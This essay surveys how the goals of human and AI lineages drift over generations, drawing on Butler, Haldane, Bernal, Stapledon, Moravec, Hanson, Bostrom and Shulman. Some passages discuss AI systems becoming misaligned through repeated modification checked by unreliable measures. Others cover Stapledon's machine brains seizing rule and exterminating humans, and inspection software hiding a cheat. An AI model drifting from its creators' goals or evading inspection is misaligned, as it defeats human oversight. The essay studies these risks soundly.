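# Why Long-Run Descendants May Not Share Their Creators' Goals

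## What the claim says and how a lineage's goals can change

Value drift is change over time in what a person, a society or a lineage wants for its own sake. A lineage is a chain of agents in which each generation makes, raises, trains or designs the next, such as a family or a series of AI systems that each help build their replacement. The next agent in the chain is a successor, and any later one is a descendant. Writers on the long-term future study value drift because future people and machines will act on their own values and may care little for those of the people who came before them. Many of these writers expect drift in any lineage.

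In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, the essayist Brian Tomasik uses the common example of medieval peasants, who he suggests might recoil from today's sexual freedom, irreligion, equality of the sexes and racial tolerance. He also quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who said in 2018 that the average person of even fifty years earlier would have thought him hopelessly immoral, and that human values are "completely a moving target".

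If Tomasik is right about the peasants, a lineage came to approve of things its ancestors thought wicked within about 25 generations. Nobody planned the change, and human brains hardly evolved in that time. But we can't ask a medieval peasant what he would think, and Tomasik's list includes only differences. A villager of 1300 would recognise plenty in modern life, such as affection for children or the wish to be respected by neighbours. The economist Robin Hanson similarly said in a talk, according to the notes in Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, that people still get hungry and sleepy and need shelter, while their laws and mission statements have changed a good deal. Some of the peasant's horror may also come from his beliefs rather than his goals. If he expects God to punish the whole village for its sinners, he has a reason to fear them that his descendants lack.

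### Three claims of different strength

People who say that descendants will go their own way may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that descendants will change the world, since this takes only power and time. Farmers cleared forests that foragers had left standing, and a descendant with the same goals as his ancestor but a thousand times the means would also remake the landscape. A record of growing capability is enough to support this claim, and hardly anyone disputes it.

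A bolder claim is that the descendants' values will differ from ours. No amount of visible change in the world can establish this, because ancestors and descendants who want the same things can produce different results if their knowledge or resources differ. The evidence has to come from comparing what they want, after setting aside those differences.

The strongest version of the claim is that descendants' goals can differ from their creators' without limit, so that given enough time, descendants might want almost anything. Past change alone cannot prove this. An argument for it also needs a process that keeps changing values, usually modeled as a random walk, and a reason to think that neither biology nor competition nor deliberate effort will stop that change.

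Tomasik comes close to this position. He imagines a small mammal, 50 million years ago, that studies its ancestors, finds that tails have been getting longer (a trend he made up), and predicts that they will keep getting longer. He argues that people who notice growing compassion over the last few centuries and forecast a compassionate posthuman future may be making the same mistake. He expects our descendants to differ from us as much as we differ from those mammals, in their values as in everything else, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks otherwise.

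The analogy works well against people who extrapolate a trend they happen to like, but it is weaker support for change without limit. Humans and that early mammal both seek food, warmth and safety for their young, so some goals have lasted 50 million years. The warning against extrapolation also applies to drift itself, because the long trend of changing values could end. Tomasik thinks values might eventually lock in for good, though probably not soon, and perhaps only after they have become almost completely alien to people alive now.

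### Values, beliefs, circumstances and means

Ordinary decision theory, as Hanson explained in his talk, splits a decision into values and beliefs about facts. Beliefs should change as an agent learns, but the theory assumes that values stay constant. Let an agent's values be a rule *V* that takes a set of beliefs *b* and returns preferences *V*(*b*). The ancestor prefers *V*(*b*) and the descendant prefers *V*′(*b*′). If only the beliefs have changed, the ancestor would share the descendant's preferences if it learned what the descendant knows. Value drift in the strict sense is a change from *V* to *V*′, which means the two would want different things under at least some sets of shared beliefs.

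In *Mere Christianity*, C. S. Lewis (1952) gave a well-known example of a change in belief. The English once executed people as witches and later stopped. Lewis denied that this was a moral advance. He argued that people stopped because they no longer believed in witches, and that anyone who believed some neighbours were killing others with the devil's help would still want the harshest penalty for them. But many people today oppose the death penalty for every crime and would oppose it even for a proven witch. In their case, *V* appears to have changed along with *b*.

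Conduct can also change because circumstances do. Foragers short of food have sometimes left newborns to die, and their well-fed descendants condemn it, though both may hold that only extreme need can excuse a killing. The same happens within a single life. *Concrete Ways to Reduce Risks of Value Drift and Lifestyle Drift*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates value drift, an internal change in someone's values or motivation, from "lifestyle drift", an outside change that makes it hard to act on them. For example, a donor who now has to support a sick parent may give less to strangers while caring about them as much as ever.

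People can easily mistake a change of means for a change of values. Suppose a man buys land to make his family secure. His granddaughter wants the same security but finds a better way to achieve it, so she sells the land and trains as a nurse. He may see this as a betrayal, even though she shares his goal.

However, a goal that an agent first pursues as a means to something else can become something it wants for its own sake, as when a miser who began by saving for old age comes to want money for itself. Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) call this process intrinsification in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, and they think it could also happen to AI agents. If certain conditions often coincide with an agent's successes, the agent may come to seek those conditions whether or not they serve its original aim. A tactic that one generation adopts for good reason may in this way become something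 a later generation values for its own sake.

Philosophers disagree about where moral convictions belong in this scheme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, some see moral disagreements as conflicts of belief, while non-cognitivists see them as clashes of attitude. If moral convictions are beliefs, the peasant's descendants may have corrected an error or made one, but if they are attitudes, the descendants have come to want something else. In both cases the peasant's convictions no longer govern what his descendants do, which is what matters to anyone who hoped to steer them.

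### How the values of a lineage change

A lineage's values themselves change when living agents change their minds, when new agents inherit values imperfectly, or when power shifts between agents whose values already differ.

Changes of mind are the easiest to observe. Hanson's *Old Folks See Culture Change* describes people old enough to remember learning different values from the ones their culture now teaches. Neither set came with a detailed justification. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that groups also gain and lose collective goals, and that an AI agent's goals can drift in this way only if the agent keeps adapting after training. Developers can prevent this drift by freezing the model, but they then lose whatever it might have learned.

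Faulty inheritance can change a lineage's goals even if each member keeps the same goals for life. Children learn from other children, and from events their parents never saw. A simulation in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) is somewhat similar. Researchers gave language models personas with value profiles drawn from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and had them hold repeated conversations. Few personas drifted: 1.9% on a strict criterion and 0.8% on a lenient one for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 6.4% and 2.4% for the least stable model, Gemma-4-E4B. Yet the mix of values in the simulated population was distorted.

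Both results can hold because the researchers measured drift by comparing each persona's full history with its own first two conversations, so an error the model made in taking up the persona would not count. Agents in a lineage may likewise be very steady once they exist and still differ from what their makers intended, although a persona is not a child and these simulations included no successive generations.

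Agents can also pass down values through what they build. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), researchers gave self-modifying coding agents statements of values such as openness or conservation. Some of the statements led to larger and more complex programs on all six tasks, and the researchers conclude that such choices become part of the code that later iterations inherit. Self-modification narrowed the differences in performance between agents with different values, so the effect did not simply compound. Still, a preference could continue to shape a lineage through its tools even if no later agent holds it.

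Power can shift from one set of values to another even if all adults keep their values and all children inherit them unchanged. Suppose that people who hold value A own 1% of all resources and people who hold value B own the rest, and that A's resources grow 5% more per generation than B's. After *n* generations the ratio of A's resources to B's is (1/99) × 1.05<sup>*n*</sup>, which passes 1 in the 95th generation, when A's holders own more than half of all resources. This is an example of selection, in which some values become more common because their holders multiply or gain resources faster. Luck can also shift power, even when neither side has a lasting advantage. Tomasik's example is a pair of investors, one of whom puts money into Google and the other into Pets.com.

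On their own, shifts of power only change how common existing values are. A population that starts with values A and B can end up all A or all B, but it can't arrive at a new value C. Goals can therefore keep changing without limit only if new values keep appearing, either because agents change their minds or because they pass on their values imperfectly. Tomasik argues that if the competing values are fixed, a value's current share of wealth and power roughly predicts its later share, but that this prediction fails if the values themselves mutate.

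Hanson drew similar distinctions in a 2018 post, "On Value Drift", which Tomasik quotes. Internal drift is change inside one mind. Cultural drift is change in the values of many people together, and it includes much of the change between generations. Influence drift is the random movement of power among agents, while competition moves power towards the values that keep winning. A remedy for one of these may not affect the others. Hanson thought it might be possible to build competitive AIs whose values are held in small, modular parts, stored redundantly and insulated from changes to the rest of the system. Internal and cultural drift might affect such AIs much less than they affect humans, but influence drift and competition would still change which values prevailed among them.

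### Counting the long run in handovers

Forecasts of divergence usually concern "the long run", but calendar years are a poor measure of it because time alone doesn't change goals. A machine switched off for ten thousand years still has the goals it started with. Goals change when a child grows up, an adult reconsiders, or an engineer retrains a model. Each such step is a handover, in which goals pass from an agent to its successor or to a modified version of itself.

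The number of handovers matters because even a small chance of change at each one adds up. If each handover has a 1% chance of altering the lineage's goals, independently of the others, the chance that the goals stay intact through *n* handovers is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. That is about 37% after 100 handovers and under 1% after 500. With human generations of 25 years, 500 handovers take 12,500 years, roughly the time since farming began. An AI system that its developers retrain every week goes through 500 handovers in less than ten years.

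The 1% is invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that it stays constant. A lineage that learned to make each handover safer than the last could do far better, though whether any agent can preserve its goals this way is a large, separate question. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a test that misses a fault once will probably miss it again. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, develops this worry. Its author, writing with Alek Westover and Anshul Khandelwal, hypothesises that after enough successive modifications an AI system will become misaligned, meaning that it no longer pursues what its creators want. This could happen even if the developers select every modification for good behaviour, as long as they rely on fixed and unreliable measures of it. The author does not think the hypothesis always holds.

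Handovers also differ in how much they change. Copying a program exactly changes nothing, but a new design may change almost everything, so any measure of long-run change has to include the size of each step. Tomasik expects the steps to be larger for machines. Human brains are similar to one another and evolve slowly, which he thinks partly explains why some principles appear in every culture. Software goals are far easier to edit than human ones, and a computer's whole architecture can change quickly. He concludes that human-level AI might speed up drift considerably unless people make vigorous efforts to prevent it.

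The expectation that descendants will diverge does not depend on a fast takeoff, or "foom", in which an AI improves itself so quickly that it outgrows the rest of the world. A slow lineage also goes through handovers, but over more years.

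## Early forecasts of descendants with their own purposes, 1863 to 1991

In June 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life whose common ancestor was the lever, and argued that humans were building the creature that would succeed them as ruler of the earth.

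### Butler's machines and why they might be kind

In Butler's mechanical kingdom, people take the place of natural selection by copying the designs that serve them and dropping the others, so watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. Butler found a rudimentary organ in the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which was once broad and flat to keep the hot bowl from marking the table and shrank when smokers no longer needed it. He thought human selection worked faster than natural selection, though less surely. He also saw that people kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and he expected this power to do for machines what intellect had done for humans.

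This mechanism does not favor machines with wants of their own, because the ones that spread are those people find useful. Butler's future machines have no ambition or wants. They gain supremacy because more people every day spend their lives tending and improving them.

Butler guessed that machines would treat us well. Humans look after the horses, dogs and sheep they depend on, and machines would depend on humans to feed them, repair them and build new ones. His guess applied only until machines could reproduce without help, and he thought people would work towards that day because it was in their interest. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests his conjecture in a mathematical model.

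Butler's comparison of humans to livestock is less comforting than he made it sound. A shepherd feeds his flock well, but he also decides which rams breed and when each sheep dies. Butler pointed out that machines cannot eat us, which removes one danger. But a master who depends on his servants has a reason to keep them alive and working without having any reason to care what they want.

### Haldane, Bernal and Stapledon: humanity divides

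Between the world wars, three British writers expected humans themselves to change, the first being the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Haldane's first essay on the subject became a bestseller and started a chain of similar speculation.

In his essay *Daedalus; or, Science and the future* (1924), Haldane argued that moral virtues are a matter of quantity, a mean between two extremes, so a change in the scale of human power can make a good action bad. He gave the example of resignation to epidemic disease, which had been a religious virtue but became a fault once people understood hygiene. Like C. S. Lewis's example of the end of witch executions, this is a change in beliefs rather than values.

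Haldane's other mechanism would change values directly. He noted that tiny changes in certain glands greatly affect a person's character, and that breeders had already altered animal species enormously. He thought that if people applied the same methods to themselves, they might change the national character as quickly as they changed institutions. He imagined election placards promising voters more musicians, or a prehensile tail for their great-grandchildren. Haldane concluded that "no beliefs, no values, no institutions are safe". He offered the best-known part of the essay, in which France produces 60,000 children a year in artificial wombs by 1968, only as an illustration, and admitted that exact prophecy was almost hopeless.

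He went further in "The Last Judgment" (1927), which he wrote as a broadcast to infants on Venus some forty million years from now. In the story, the people of Earth have stopped evolving by the year five million because they have abolished natural selection and prevent slower hereditary changes at their source. They devote their 3,000-year lives to friendship, art and music. Their tidal power stations slow the planet's rotation until the moon begins to fall towards it, and most people do nothing to stop this.

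A few hundred thousand others decide to breed a race that can live on Venus. They select the parents of each generation and let anyone unwilling leave, so only people who put the project above their own happiness remain. Their descendants lose pity, pride and any personal preference about whom they mate with. When the last ship from Earth arrives, the colonists can no longer have fertile children with its crew, and they use the crew for experiments.

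The story shows how voluntary sorting, selective breeding and isolation could lead two populations from the same stock to want very different things. In an epilogue, Haldane argued that people ignore most of the great ideals of earlier ages, and that the Pilgrim Fathers would have been less happy in the America of the 1920s than they had been in England under James I. He saw no reason why his own ideals should come true, because human ideals are products of natural processes that do not conform to them. That is a fair reason to doubt that our ideals will prevail by default, but it doesn't show that they will fail, and the Pilgrims are only one case.

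The physicist J. D. Bernal made the most detailed argument of the three in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). He described a loop in which people pursue what they want and change as they get it, so that "becoming different we desire something new". He expected surgery to speed this up. The mind evolved together with the body, so any deep change to the body would also change the mind in ways nobody could foresee, and he thought people would probably go ahead without considering this. He also suggested that our descendants might "live to think instead of thinking to live", an early example of what Hendrycks and colleagues call intrinsification.

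Bernal asked readers to take his chapter on the body as a fable. It describes a brain in a short cylinder, with an artificial heart and lungs. The brain controls distant sense organs and eventually joins its thoughts with those of other brains.

In his chapter on how humanity might split, Bernal argued that scientists who rebuilt their own bodies would differ from other people far more deeply than past aristocracies had. Those aristocracies never separated permanently because their differences were superficial and other people could catch up with them. The scientists and like-minded technicians might make up a tenth of the world's population. The rest, well fed and at peace, might leave them alone until it was too late to intervene. Scientists would come to identify with the progress of science rather than with any nation or with humanity. They might then reduce the numbers of ordinary humans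 in self-defence, or move into space and manage the Earth as a "human zoo" whose inhabitants did not know they were in one.

Bernal also gave three reasons why a split might not happen. Science needs money and labour from outside, it recruits talent from the whole population, and scientists feel as attached to humanity as anyone else. He thought these obstacles would weaken as scientific institutions gained their own funds and schools taught everyone to value science. He offered little evidence for this, and he admitted there was no precedent for a new type developing within a single society. He gave his whole scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance" without saying how he reached that figure.

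In *Last and First Men* (1930), the novelist and philosopher Olaf Stapledon told the story of a long succession of human species. He called the book an attempt at myth rather than prophecy, but he thought it certain that more developed minds would find many of our ideals childish.

In one episode, the third human species tries to create a superior mind. It grows a brain that fills a turret forty feet across and has intense curiosity but no fear, tenderness or sexual desire. The brain solves its makers' problems so well that it becomes their ruler, and after 3,000 years it creates about ten thousand more like itself. When these Great Brains order the slaughter of all useless animals, most of the third species, who revere animals, rebel.

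Nearly all the Great Brains in Stapledon's story depend on their makers for the electricity that pumps their blood, and the rest need them for food. Instead of treating the rebels better, the Brains breed a docile variety of human whose will they can control from a distance, and use it to kill almost everyone else. The story can't show how likely this is, but it reveals a gap in Butler's conjecture that machines would treat humans well because they needed them, since such machines might instead replace the humans they had with more obedient ones.

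### Moravec's machines as heirs

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis attacked the ambition to remake human nature. According to Bostrom, such ideas appeared mainly in science fiction in the decades after the Second World War. The roboticist Hans Moravec took up the idea of machine successors again in *Mind Children* (1988) and welcomed them.

Moravec argued that genes once carried nearly everything one human generation passed to the next, but that culture now carries a growing share. Culture still needs human bodies and brains to keep it going. Machines that could maintain, copy and improve themselves would end that need, and cultural evolution could continue without us. Moravec compared this with the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith's theory that life began with self-copying clay crystals and that DNA later displaced them.

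Moravec thought of these machines as humanity's children. They would work for us for a time and then seek their own fortunes, as grown children do, while we faded away. He believed that little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us, perhaps even the detailed workings of individual minds. That may comfort a parent who mainly hopes to pass on knowledge, but a machine could remember all our goals without sharing any of them.

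Moravec also did not expect people to keep their goals by uploading their minds to computers. He argued that an uploaded person would have to keep replacing parts of herself to match her competitors, until outside challenges had shaped her more than her own wishes had. He thought this differed from ordinary death mainly in being more gradual. His argument depends on constant competition, since a person without rivals could stay as she was.

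### Farmer and Belin's case for acting early

J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Alletta Belin, a lawyer, predicted in *Artificial Life* (Farmer and Belin 1990, published as a book chapter in 1991) that artificial organisms would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years. They also predicted that these organisms would reproduce and evolve into something other than their original form. Computer viruses already met most of Farmer and Belin's criteria for life, but they could evolve only with the help of human programmers.

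The mechanism is the inheritance of acquired traits. A giraffe that stretches its neck can't pass the extra length to its calves, but people can teach their children what they have learned, so culture changes much faster than bodies do. Artificial organisms would also be able to pass on acquired changes to their own design. At first, humans would rewrite the machines' blueprints for commercial purposes, much as Butler had described. As the machines became more intelligent, they could take over the rewriting. Their evolution would then no longer depend on lucky mutations, and usefulness to humans would no longer determine which designs survived.

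Farmer and Belin thought economic incentives made artificial life unavoidable. They pointed to a NASA study of machines that would mine aluminium on the moon and build copies of themselves. A first shipment of only 100 metric tons would be enough to start the process, and the return on it would be almost unlimited.

Following Moravec, they assumed that computing power grows about a thousandfold every twenty years. They estimated that the brain has 10<sup>10</sup> neurons, each switching at 100 bits per second, for a total of 10<sup>12</sup> bits per second, and they expected computers to match that by about 2025. If the estimate were too low by a factor of 1,000, the date would be only twenty years later. They considered software much harder to predict.

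Farmer and Belin expected humans to choose the first forms and "innate drives" of these organisms, and urged them to choose well while they could. Their plainest warning about losing control was that once self-reproducing war machines exist, people may be unable to dismantle them, even if they change their minds. They therefore hoped for treaties before such machines were built. Even their good outcome would separate humans from their descendants. They compared it to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*, in which Earth's children become telepathic and grow so far beyond their parents that they become strangers to them.

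Starting early, as Farmer and Belin advised, helps only if the effects last. Organisms that rewrite themselves and compete for resources might soon lose the drives that humans gave them, and Farmer and Belin offered no reason to think otherwise. The faster these organisms can change, the more urgent the advice becomes, but the harder it is to believe that following it would have a lasting effect.

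### Would change continue, and could anyone stop it?

Most of these writers argued from trends that change would continue. Butler pointed to the rapid improvement of machines. Farmer and Belin pointed to the growth of computing and to the fact that no species has lasted forever. But no extinct species could deliberately correct its own heredity. Haldane imagined a species that could, and in "The Last Judgment" the people of Earth keep their way of life for more than thirty million years. He never explained why people with better values could not use the same methods to preserve those values.

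Bernal took the possibility of a halt more seriously. He thought people might find that food, friendship, love-making and dancing absorbed all their energy, and so settle permanently into a golden age. Alternatively, he thought hatred of machines might grow faster than the power of the people who built them.

The writers did even less to show that the process was unstoppable. Butler ended his letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, humans were already slaves. But a society can ban some machines and keep others, as Butler recognised in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose people have destroyed their more recent inventions and kept the older ones. Farmer and Belin called artificial life inevitable, yet they hoped that treaties could keep it out of armies, where the pressure to build it would surely be strong. The philosopher Bertrand Russell,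 who answered Haldane in *Icarus* (1924), could at least imagine circumstances, however unlikely, in which ethics or society restrained the power of science, according to The New Atlantis' *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited*.

Bernal came closest to explaining why nobody could stop the process. He argued that technical changes give more power to the groups that bring them about, and that so far those groups had always beaten their opponents. But their success up to 1929 does not guarantee that they will keep winning. To prove his case, he would have needed to show that anyone who holds back will lose to someone who doesn't, and that no agreement or authority could bind them both.

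## Competition and space settlement as causes of divergence, from 1998

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) argued mathematically that those who hold back lose, a claim Bernal had left unproved. He considered settlers spreading from star to star under no common authority, and concluded that those at the front would come to care mainly about staying there, whatever the people who launched the first ship had wanted.

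### Why speed wins at the frontier

In Hanson's model, craft called seeds land at "oases", such as stars, where they find usable resources. A seed grows into a colony, which later launches seeds towards more distant oases. Many seeds break down or hit dust on the way. Hanson assumed that colonists' values vary or can mutate, that colonies are free to act on those values, and that an empty oasis goes to whoever lands first. He thought property rights in empty star systems would be especially hard to enforce against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

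A colony that waits can build more seeds, while one that launches early gains time. Let *x* be the distance from one colony to the next and *T* the time from one landing to the next. In simplified form, the expected number of new colonies that each colony founds at the front is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

where *R* is the colony's resources at launch, *C* is the cost of a seed, and *A* is the number of seeds that must leave for one to arrive. The lineage advances at an average speed of *x*/*T*.

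If colonists at the front can keep *G* above 1, their numbers grow. Some of them could then pull ahead by launching a little sooner or flying a little farther, though they would have fewer surviving offspring. Their descendants become the new front, and the same reasoning applies to them. The process stops only when the front moves at the highest *x*/*T* that still allows *G* to equal 1, which means that on average one seed from each colony survives.

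In an example with invented numbers, two kinds of colonist fly ten light-years between stars at half the speed of light, so each trip takes 20 years. Settled colonists spend 100 years at each star and found ten new colonies, while hasty colonists spend 50 years and found barely more than one. The settled colonists soon far outnumber the hasty ones, but they take 120 years for each step instead of 70. The hasty colonists therefore reach stars 1,000 light-years away after about 7,000 years, 5,000 years before the settled ones.

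In this example, the colonization front fills with the descendants of those who hurried, without anyone changing their mind. Hanson expected that colonists who fell behind, if they kept their ancestors' preferences, would also hurry and chase the front rather than build lasting civilizations. He compared the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

Hanson presented this as a consequence of his assumptions, and he listed what he had left out. In his model, technology never changes and colonies never coordinate. He also did not model slower waves of colonists with different preferences, who might use what the first wave left behind. This omission matters because most settled space eventually lies far behind the front, so the values that win at the front may not be those most descendants hold. In Hanson (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our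 descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

Divergence also depends on the number of generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make short trips, which gives selection many generations to work on, whereas craft sent directly over very long distances would need few. A lineage that moves ten light-years at a time goes through a billion handovers to cover ten billion light-years. For a 99% chance of keeping its goals throughout, it would need an error rate of at most about one in 100 billion per handover. With three handovers, one in 300 would be enough. But the long-range plan in *Space races* is not the fastest possible, so competition might push settlers away from it.

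### Bostrom's outsourcers and drudges

Competition could have similar effects without interstellar travel. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) criticised the belief that, because evolution has already produced consciousness and reason, it will keep producing good outcomes. He described two ways in which life could continue to become more complex and capable while everything people care about disappeared, though he did not predict such a disaster.

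He called the first scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers". It begins when people upload their minds to computers and some of them make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate parts of a mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and to connect parts from different minds. Parts that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which spreads the standard. An upload with accounts to do rents an arithmetic module instead of keeping its own. Later it rents a language module, and finally an executive module that reads its goals and manages its affairs.

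Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, but they are less efficient and lose out over time. Eventually there may be no human-like minds left, only single modules and vast colonies of them. If none of these is conscious, the society is rich and intelligent but nobody exists to benefit from it. Bostrom admitted that the most efficient bundle of abilities might be roughly the size of a human mind, but he saw no compelling reason to count on it.

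In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers may stay conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. People enjoy jokes, games, love and art because these tastes helped their ancestors reproduce. If non-stop repetitive work becomes more advantageous in future, workers who want nothing else will multiply.

Bostrom argues that this has not already happened partly because human preferences have not adapted to modern conditions. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate constantly to sperm banks, but hardly anyone does. Humans also reproduce slowly, whereas a copy of an upload would be an adult immediately, so the upload population might double in days. Even settlers spreading in all directions at the speed of light could not gain resources as fast as such a population could grow. Average income would then fall until most uploads could no longer afford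 to copy themselves often.

He considered whether art and play might survive as signals of quality, as the peacock's tail does. He doubted it, partly because auditors might be able to inspect a mind directly, which would take fewer resources than writing poetry to impress people.

A small growth advantage, if it lasts, is enough for a new type of agent to become the majority. Suppose the type begins as one in a million of the population and grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster than the rest. After *t* years the ratio of the new type to the rest is 10<sup>−6</sup> × *e*<sup>0.001*t*</sup>, which reaches 1 after about 13,800 years. Halfway through that period, the type is still only about one in a thousand, so hardly anyone would notice it. Going from half the population to 99% takes another 4,600 years. Among uploads that copy themselves every few days, the advantage might be 0.1 percentage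 points a day, and the new type would then reach half the population in 38 years. This calculation assumes that offspring inherit their parents' traits perfectly, whereas the Price equation from evolutionary biology also allows for offspring that differ from their parents.

It is doubtful that an advantage would stay the same for 13,800 years. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that technology now changes too quickly for selection to finish sorting the institutions that suit any one stage of it. But he adds that if technological progress eventually slows or stops, one set of practices could remain advantageous indefinitely, in which case the freedom of the last few centuries would be a poor guide to the far future.

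### The case for a singleton

Bostrom called agents "eudaemonic" if they remain conscious and keep interests beyond work. They might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive, perhaps without falling in number, while controlling a shrinking share of the world's wealth. He considered the second outcome a disaster too, because others would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives.

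One remedy would be to stop their competitors from appearing. Error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfect, but agents also change as they learn, grow and combine modules. Preventing every such change might require a completely static society. Some people alive today would also gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, so in a sense the competitors already exist.

The other remedy is to change which minds succeed, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising human-like minds. Bostrom gave three reasons why a free market alone would not protect such minds. More productive agents might rob them or manipulate the law against them. The human-like minds' own values might change. Finally, even if a million people all wanted human-like minds to exist in the distant future, each could leave the others to pay for it.

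A single country could adopt the tax, but it would become less productive than its rivals. Selection would then act on countries instead of individuals, and the countries without the tax would grow fastest. A government that foresaw this might drop the policy before it fell behind. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, could keep such a policy, because it would have no rivals.

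A singleton in this sense could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a shared moral code that provided for its own enforcement. Bostrom considered one other route, in which factions fight until a permanent alliance wins and protects its eudaemonic members. He thought this would be a wasteful, indirect way to reach a singleton, since the alliance would itself be a kind of singleton.

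The argument depends on the things we value being a handicap in competition. If conscious or playful minds also work best, competition will preserve them and no tax is needed to protect them. Bostrom saw no strong reason to assume either case. He also warned that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, so his argument is about what controlling evolution would require and doesn't establish that anyone should try to build a singleton.

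### Winning first and spending later

Carl Shulman questioned whether agents that value something besides growth must compete less well, on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012). He imagined two civilizations that start expanding from neighbouring stars at about the same time: the Locusts, who want only to expand as fast as possible, and the Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with people leading happy lives. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians can expand almost exactly as fast, because they can put off making anyone happy until they have reached the most distant galaxies available.

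The Eudaimonians' probes must carry an extra instruction telling them what to do after the race. But each probe already carries an AI, star maps and a huge library of technology, so the instruction might add only a billionth to its stored data, which are a small part of its mass. Shulman guessed that the extra load might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, which would matter far less than random differences in the spacing of stars.

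In an endless universe, even this tiny handicap would eventually be decisive. If the Eudaimonians began ten light-years ahead, the Locusts would catch up after about ten trillion light-years. But the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, and Shulman put the limit at a few billion light-years, so the race would end long before the handicap mattered. Extra speed would also gain less as unclaimed galaxies ran out, and the Eudaimonians could stop using extra resources to achieve it.

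A commenter, apparently Hanson, accepted the logic but said the plan needs a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. The AI researcher Paul Christiano elaborated on the argument in 2013.

If Shulman is right, selection shapes what agents do during the race but has little effect on what they want. An observer could then infer almost nothing about the colonists' values from their hasty behaviour at Hanson's frontier. Values with a large share of the frontier at the start would end up with a large share of the galaxies.

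But the plan works only if the goal survives the race. A Eudaimonian probe has to make sure that all its successors will eventually stop and make people happy. An agent that is content for any successor to hold power can skip this work. It can adopt an untested design or send out copies without worrying about what they will become. Agents that care less about passing on their exact goals may therefore win.

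Shulman's figure of one part in a trillion covers the burden of carrying an instruction, but not of checking that successors will obey it. Suppose each step from star to star takes a century and a careful lineage spends one extra day per step on checks, making it about one part in 36,500 slower. A careless lineage that starts ten light-years behind would catch up after about 365,000 light-years, well within the reachable universe. The careful lineage might avoid the delay by running its checks in flight, when a probe is mostly idle. Checking an exact copy may also take almost no effort. Checking is likely to take more effort when a successor has a new design, which is also when a careless lineage could gain most from going ahead without checks.

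Britain's loss of its American colonies is a rough parallel from human history. After independence, they did more to spread English than many colonies that never rebelled. If Britain had founded only colonies it could control, it would have avoided the rebellion but had less influence.

However, a lineage that takes little care over what its successors are like will leave few descendants like itself, and its carelessness may disappear along with its other traits. Competition may therefore favour an intermediate degree of faithfulness in passing on values. Values would then keep changing, and selection would keep acting on the new ones. Whether this happens or Shulman's patient agents succeed depends largely on how many resources an agent needs to pass on its goals reliably.

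### Three ways to stop the process

Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future could be good or bad. His historical example is farming, which produced more food from the same land than foraging did. Farmers therefore became more numerous and tended to win fights over territory, and foragers had to move, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were sicker and worse fed than foragers. Nobody at the time chose this outcome for humanity or could have organised people to refuse it.

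Ben Garfinkel, who supervised Assadi's research, drew a broader conclusion from the same history. He argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that under strong competition or substantial random drift "no generation ever really gets to choose the future". Nobody decided that complex states should arise or that slavery should become common. He therefore finds it unclear what people mean when they worry about humanity "losing control" of its future. He thinks the worry might be described more precisely as a fear of missing a rare chance to take control, and that missing it would be a loss only if the generation that took control would have chosen something better than the default.

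When a reader asked whether human values would drift arbitrarily far without new technology, Garfinkel answered "Certainly not". He thinks technological and economic change caused most of the difference between societies in 10,000 BC and AD 1000, and to a significant degree caused the changes in values too. So the rise of farming is good evidence that competition can impose a way of life on people who would have refused it, but much weaker evidence that competition can change their descendants' values without limit.

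Assadi names three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future. The first is a world government, which could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but do harm in the long run. No state has ever ruled the whole world, though political units have grown from bands to empires and superpowers, which may suggest that one eventually will. Even a world government that lasted a million years would exist for only a tiny part of the time that Earth can support life.

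Strong multilateral coordination could also limit competition without a central ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves. Coordination between states is harder because they can hide their strength and break their promises.

Machines might one day enforce treaties, but Assadi uses a 2015 programming contest to show how this could go wrong. Contestants wrote software for an imaginary nuclear inspection, hiding a way to cheat in code that looked legitimate. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a genuine warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

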